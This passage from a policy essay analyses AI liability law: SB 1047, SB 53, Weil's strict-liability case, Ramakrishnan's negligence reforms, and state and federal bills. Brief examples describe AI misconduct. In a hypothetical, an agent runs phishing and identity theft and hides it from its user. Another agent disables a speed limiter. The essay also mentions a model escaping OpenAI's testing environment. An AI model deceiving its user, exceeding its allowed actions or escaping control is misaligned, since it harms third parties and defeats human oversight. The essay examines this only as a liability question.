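The final text of SB 1047 extended the developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the stranger's $200,000 copy. The drafters presumably meant the opposite, since they treated the largest and most expensive fine-tuning jobs as creating a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer. The literal wording still wouldn't have protected a careless developer, who also had to guard against the original model materially enabling a critical harm, and whose safety protocol had to address later modifications.

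The April text was tougher because it required the developer's protocol to give reasonable assurance either that nobody would use the model to produce a copy with a dangerous capability, or that the safeguards would prevent critical harm. In the example, someone produced such a copy and the safeguards didn't prevent critical harm, so the Attorney General could argue that the protocol had never given reasonable assurance. The developer would reply that reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, and that a court should judge the protocol by what people knew when the developer adopted it.

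The developer's argument seems stronger. The April text also required a new state agency to draft jury instructions for cases under the bill, taking into account how rigorous the developer's protocol was and how it compared with those of similar companies. Those factors would matter little if a developer were liable however careful it had been.

Even so, opponents had good reason to worry about the earlier versions. Under the April text, the original developer remained responsible for a model no matter how much an outsider changed it. By June, the bill ended that responsibility once the changes used nearly a third of the computing power a covered model needed for its original training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that below this limit the original developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of the model, and doubted that a developer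 could do so. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on the equivalent of about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many.

Under the early text of SB 1047, a developer that couldn't give reasonable assurance about altered copies of its model would have broken the rules before anyone was hurt. Keeping the weights private might have been the safest response. For open-source developers, the early text looked more like a possible ban on releasing powerful models than like strict liability.

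### What the charge gets right

The claim that SB 1047 imposed strict liability could mean that developers would be liable without being at fault, that they would be liable for other people's misuse, or that the standard was so vague that they couldn't rely on having taken care as a defence.

The bill's text gives very little support to the claim that it imposed liability without fault. One source of support is the literal reading of section 22603(c). Another is that a developer could break some of the bill's administrative rules while being careful about safety, for instance by missing the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, but this wouldn't make the developer liable for whatever its model does. Even Anthropic, which the bill was likely to cover, described the earlier version as a form of negligence liability. According to Brice, Anthropic objected that the Attorney General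 could sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened.

The claim about misuse is correct if the developer was careless. The final text covered harm that a model "materially enabled", and it required developers to plan for people removing their safeguards. Wiener told Piper that this was nothing new, because an engine maker can already be liable if its negligent design contributes to a crash. The comparison fits accidents better than violent crimes, where a duty is harder to prove. SB 1047 would have given developers of covered models an explicit duty to guard against some violent crimes, so it was broader than existing law in this respect.

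The final text also voided any contract term that waived or shifted liability for violating the act. This mattered for open-source software, whose licences usually disclaim liability. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that broad liability waivers had been a key part of open-source software's success.

The complaint about vagueness is partly right. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. But these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so even a developer that followed an excellent protocol could have lost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had called an early version of the bill "arguably overly vague", partly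 because many of its definitions and standards depended on what was reasonable. After thousands of deaths, a jury might easily decide that one more test would have been reasonable. A cautious developer might therefore have behaved much as it would under strict liability.

Wiener answered that existing tort law is even vaguer, and that the bill at least directed developers to industry practice and government standards. He was probably right that the bill's standard was clearer, though the bill would also have made the consequences of misjudging it more serious. Unlike strict liability, even an uncertain negligence rule would have let the careful developer in the example defend itself with its test results.

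### Why Weil wanted the bill to go further

Weil had almost the opposite complaint, that the bill made developers liable "only when they fail to adopt specific precautionary measures". He raised it in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil 2024), written in May about the version with the limited duty exemption, though he praised the bill as an important first step. He argued that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliably safe, so a list of today's best precautions might not be enough. He also disliked the exemption, because a developer that reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model was harmless would not have violated the bill.

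Weil thought the Attorney General would struggle to prove that a safety plan had failed to give reasonable assurance if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. He wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than what they had to do to avoid losing in court. If they had to pay for any harm that arose from their systems' dangerous nature, they would have a reason to look for precautions that no statute or industry standard yet required.

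He also used the bill's thresholds to argue that courts should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. He argued that training a model with more than 10^26 operations is clearly not a common activity. And if developers don't know how to make a system safe, and it could plausibly do more than $500 million of damage, he thought it hard to deny that the risk remains highly significant even with reasonable care. The first point is convincing, but the second depends on the model, because a model could exceed the computing threshold without being able to cause a disaster.

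Weil also wanted the bill to include the other parts of his scheme, compulsory insurance and punitive damages based on uninsurable risk. The April text allowed punitive damages but included no method for calculating them. He would have based the fines on risk too, rather than on training cost, which he considered easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

The legislature moved the bill further from Weil's scheme over the summer. The final text allowed punitive damages only under section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil wants to drop that kind of requirement. The final text also kept fines tied to the cost of computing power and didn't require insurance.

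In the example of the stranger's weapon, the developer's careful testing would not have been a defence under Weil's rule, but the victims' families would still have had to prove proximate cause despite the stranger's crime.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom's main objections concerned the bill's scope, not liability. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Ng welcomed the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, quoting Newsom's view that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Weil had similarly argued, when discussing the bill's fines, that a model's cost is a poor guide to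 its danger, but he concluded that the law should charge developers for risk directly.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025, *Scaling Laws*). A co-sponsor told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

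SB 53 omits SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm and its ban on releasing models that carry an unreasonable risk. It also creates no new claim for damages when a model hurts someone, so a victim in California still has to rely on ordinary tort law.

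## Is strict liability a better rule than negligence, and have lawmakers adopted it?

Strict liability would help victims most when a model does something harmful and nobody can say what its developer should have done differently. Its main drawback is that it can prevent releases that would do more good than harm. Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced strict liability bills since 2025, but none has passed.

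### Weil's case against negligence

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user, who has done nothing careless. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one that anyone knows of. If they proved that the developer had skipped a safety test, they would also have to show that the test would have caught the problem. Weil thinks this will often be difficult because AI models are opaque.

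Weil also argues that developers are best placed to look for new precautions. They can change a system's architecture, pay for more research into how models work, or use a model internally for longer before releasing it. Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide which of these is best, because the developer saves money by finding out. Customers can put some pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor, an option bystanders don't have.

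Weil also sees an advantage in liability because it doesn't require experts to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, since damages are based on injuries that have already happened. This is true of compensatory damages, but not of the punitive damages he proposes, which depend on a jury's estimate of that danger.

### How far negligence could adapt

Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove within negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it took reasonable care. He also wants courts to extend the duty of care to some purely financial and emotional harm, which would help the phishing victims.

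Courts already relax the rules on causation when those rules would defeat too many good claims. For instance, if a company fails to warn of a danger, courts often presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

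Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about the decision to release a model at all. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" on dangers that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such dangers can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict.

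This answer is convincing for a model that nobody should release, but less so for one that is useful to most customers and exposes strangers to a large risk, because "too harmful for anyone" is a hard standard to meet. Ramakrishnan's reforms would make the two rules produce similar results when a model plainly misbehaves, but a developer that could prove it had been careful would still win under negligence.

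### Benefits that developers can't charge for

Strict liability would deter the earlier 60/100 release even if the public gained another 70 from it and the release left society 30 better off. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits. A grant of 70 for the release would turn the developer's expected loss of 40 into a gain of 30. He adds that letting developers impose some of their risks on other people is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it doesn't depend on how much public good they do.

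Ramakrishnan thinks the subsidies would have to be impossibly fine-grained, because developers also decide what a model will do in particular situations. Suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $1 million a year, gives users $10 million of benefits they don't pay for, and leads to $3 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would lose $2 million by answering, so it would train the model to refuse, and society would lose $8 million in net benefits. A general grant of $100 million wouldn't change this, since the developer would receive it either way. The government would have to subsidize answers about doses specifically, along with countless other uses.

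Weil could reply that his rule covers only abnormally dangerous activities, which would probably exclude the medicine example. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw that boundary clearly. He accepts that designing new pathogens is an abnormally dangerous capability, and assumes for argument's sake that attacking critical infrastructure without human help is one too. He finds it harder to classify the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, because it helps defenders as well as attackers. He argues that the only sensible way to decide is to weigh the risks against the benefits, as a court would in a negligence case.

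The objection is strong for tools with many legitimate uses and much weaker for pathogen design. It also depends on courts doing the weighing well. If courts never examined the decision to release, negligence would allow the 60/100 release whether the public benefit was 70 or zero.

### Sellers and common activities

Courts have generally refused to apply the abnormally dangerous rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The Third Restatement's commentary on guns, which Ramakrishnan quotes, attributes the danger to "their improper use", not the sale. A developer that sells access to a model would make the same argument. That argument would be harder to make for a model that the developer runs for its own purposes, such as the one that escaped from OpenAI's testing environment in July 2026.

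Ramakrishnan also expects Weil's argument that frontier AI isn't in common usage to weaken as more companies, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous capabilities. The argument may already have a problem. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity transmission as common even where one company runs all the wires, because most people are connected to them, and frontier models similarly have many users despite having few makers.

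These are serious obstacles for a plaintiff who asks a court to adopt Weil's rule, but they don't bind a legislature, which can declare the activity abnormally dangerous.

### Would developers stop looking for risks?

A developer that tests its models thoroughly creates evidence for people who sue it. Test results can help prove that a model caused the harm, and they can show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of causation is more damaging to the developer under strict liability, because the plaintiff does not also have to prove carelessness.

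His example is a cyberattack. If the attacker used a model on the developer's own servers, the company's logs may contain evidence of it. If the attacker downloaded the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Both rules therefore give developers a reason to release the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Unlike strict liability, negligence also discourages this choice, because a developer who makes it without a good reason looks careless.

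Negligence also gives developers a reason not to document risks, because an internal report warning of a danger is some of the best evidence of carelessness a plaintiff could find. Under strict liability, such a report matters mainly for punitive damages. A strictly liable developer also has a reason to test privately, because finding a flaw before release could save it a large payout, but it has much less reason to publish the results. Weil's punitive damages would further discourage publication, since a developer's safety evaluations would be evidence of how much uninsurable risk it took.

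Negligence suits have the advantage of making plaintiffs investigate how a company behaved. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits can solve the problem under either rule. He wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their risks.

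### Bankruptcy and the cost of insurance

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three safety programmes. Under strict liability, it would expect to bear these costs:

| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost |
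|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

A comprehensive safety programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes, because proving reasonable care could save it from bankruptcy.

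His numbers support only part of this claim. If a court required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, because complying would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million it would expect to lose with the basic one. If the court required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

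Weil's compulsory insurance could do about as well. Suppose the developer also had to buy $10 billion of cover, roughly the most that Weil says current policies offer, at a price that matched the risk. Its total costs under the three programmes would be $160 million, $125 million and $215 million, so it would choose the advanced programme, at $125 million, under strict liability too. This works only if the insurer can tell the three programmes apart.

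Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to the cost of insuring against strict liability. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If the developer is strictly liable for the cyclist's broken leg, its liability insurer covers an injury that the cyclist's health insurer already covers, and the developer passes the premium on to the public in higher prices. Negligence also duplicates some coverage, but in fewer cases. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it prevents some accidents. The argument is strongest for ordinary injuries and much weaker for catastrophic risks, where even a small improvement in safety could be worth more than the extra premiums.

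### What the bills would do

Weil helped design Rhode Island's S 358, whose House version was H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or A 8833, is nearly a copy of the Rhode Island bill. Rhode Island legislators tried again with a broader bill, H 8052, also titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for states to adopt. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead protect developers, and OpenAI backed it, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026).

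| | Harm covered | What the claimant must prove | Defences | Who can sue | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H 5224 and A 8833 | Injuries to non-users from the largest models, except defamation | The model caused the injury by conduct that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime in a human, and no user or intermediary intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it | The model met the human standard of care, or merely failed to perform as expected | Injured non-users | H 5224 held for study in 2025; A 8833 in committee |
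| H 8052 | Injuries from any AI system, except defamation | Much the same, but the conduct must not result from a user's or intermediary's negligence | The same two, which also defeat claims under existing law | Anyone injured, including users | Failed |
| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | A frontier model caused the harm | None based on care | Victims and the Attorney General | Model text |
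| SB 3444 | Mass casualties and major property damage | To defeat the shield, that the developer was reckless or acted intentionally, or hadn't published the required safety documents | The shield itself | Creates no new claim | In committee |

Only the ARCH Act is fully strict. The 2025 Rhode Island bill uses the words "strictly liable", but it applies only if the model behaved in a way that would be wrongful for a human. Its sponsors said in the Rhode Island General Assembly press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) that developers wouldn't be liable if a system met the standard of care for humans doing the same task. Developers couldn't defend themselves by showing that they had taken care, so the bill would still help the phishing victims. It would also help the cyclist, provided the delivery company couldn't reasonably have anticipated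 that the agent would switch off the speed limiter. But a developer whose system was already as careful as a competent human would gain nothing under the bill from making it safer, so the bill wouldn't create the incentive Weil most wants.

H 8052 covers more people but could leave some of them worse off than under current law. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and its AI gas detector misses an odourless leak that no human could have noticed. Today, the victims could sue for negligence. Under H 8052, the developer could argue that this was a "capabilities failure", which would be an absolute defence even to a negligence claim. The bill also applies its defences to "covered models" without defining the term, apparently because the drafters deleted the 2025 definition. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H 8052 and said it created "strict liability" for certain models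 that harm non-users, but that description fits the 2025 bill better.

The ARCH Act also covers much of the deliberate misuse that the Rhode Island and New York bills leave out. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including the stranger's biological weapon in the SB 1047 example. But the bill does not require insurance, and it leaves smaller accidents to existing law, so developers would mostly become liable under it only after a catastrophe. Weil's scheme would make them pay after smaller accidents that warned of one.

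SB 3444 would require less of developers than negligence does. A careless developer would owe nothing for a catastrophe if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't been reckless. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May (BillTrack50, 2026). Illinois did enact SB 315, a transparency law modelled on those in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

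Rhode Island's legislature passed several narrower AI laws in 2026, including one on companion chatbots, but *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists the injury bill among the failures. New York's bill has been in committee since January, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), and will lapse when the legislative session ends this month.

### Would federal law displace state claims?

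Congress could override state tort law before any state adopts strict liability. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably block the ARCH Act, which names AI development as the dangerous activity. Ordinary negligence law would more likely survive because it applies to everyone.

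The effect of a Senate proposal on state tort claims is less clear. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies and that their draft would override state AI laws. A general rule of tort law may not count as an "AI law", but developers could argue that state juries shouldn't hold them liable for conduct that satisfies the federal duty. Victims could lose their right to damages altogether if the final statute blocked state claims without letting them sue under federal law.

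Weil made a similar objection in 2025 to a proposed ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, which he said would replace emerging state accountability "with no accountability at all". He is open to federal liability rules, which could be more consistent and include an insurance requirement, but he doesn't trust Congress to pass them once it has blocked the states. A savings clause in a federal law blocking state regulation would keep state tort claims available in the meantime.

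Even a savings clause might not be enough to protect state claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a negligence claim over a car with no driver's airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal safety standard that let manufacturers choose among different restraints. The Court did so even though the federal statute had a savings clause for common-law claims. To protect state claims reliably, Congress would also have to make clear that the federal AI standard is only a minimum.
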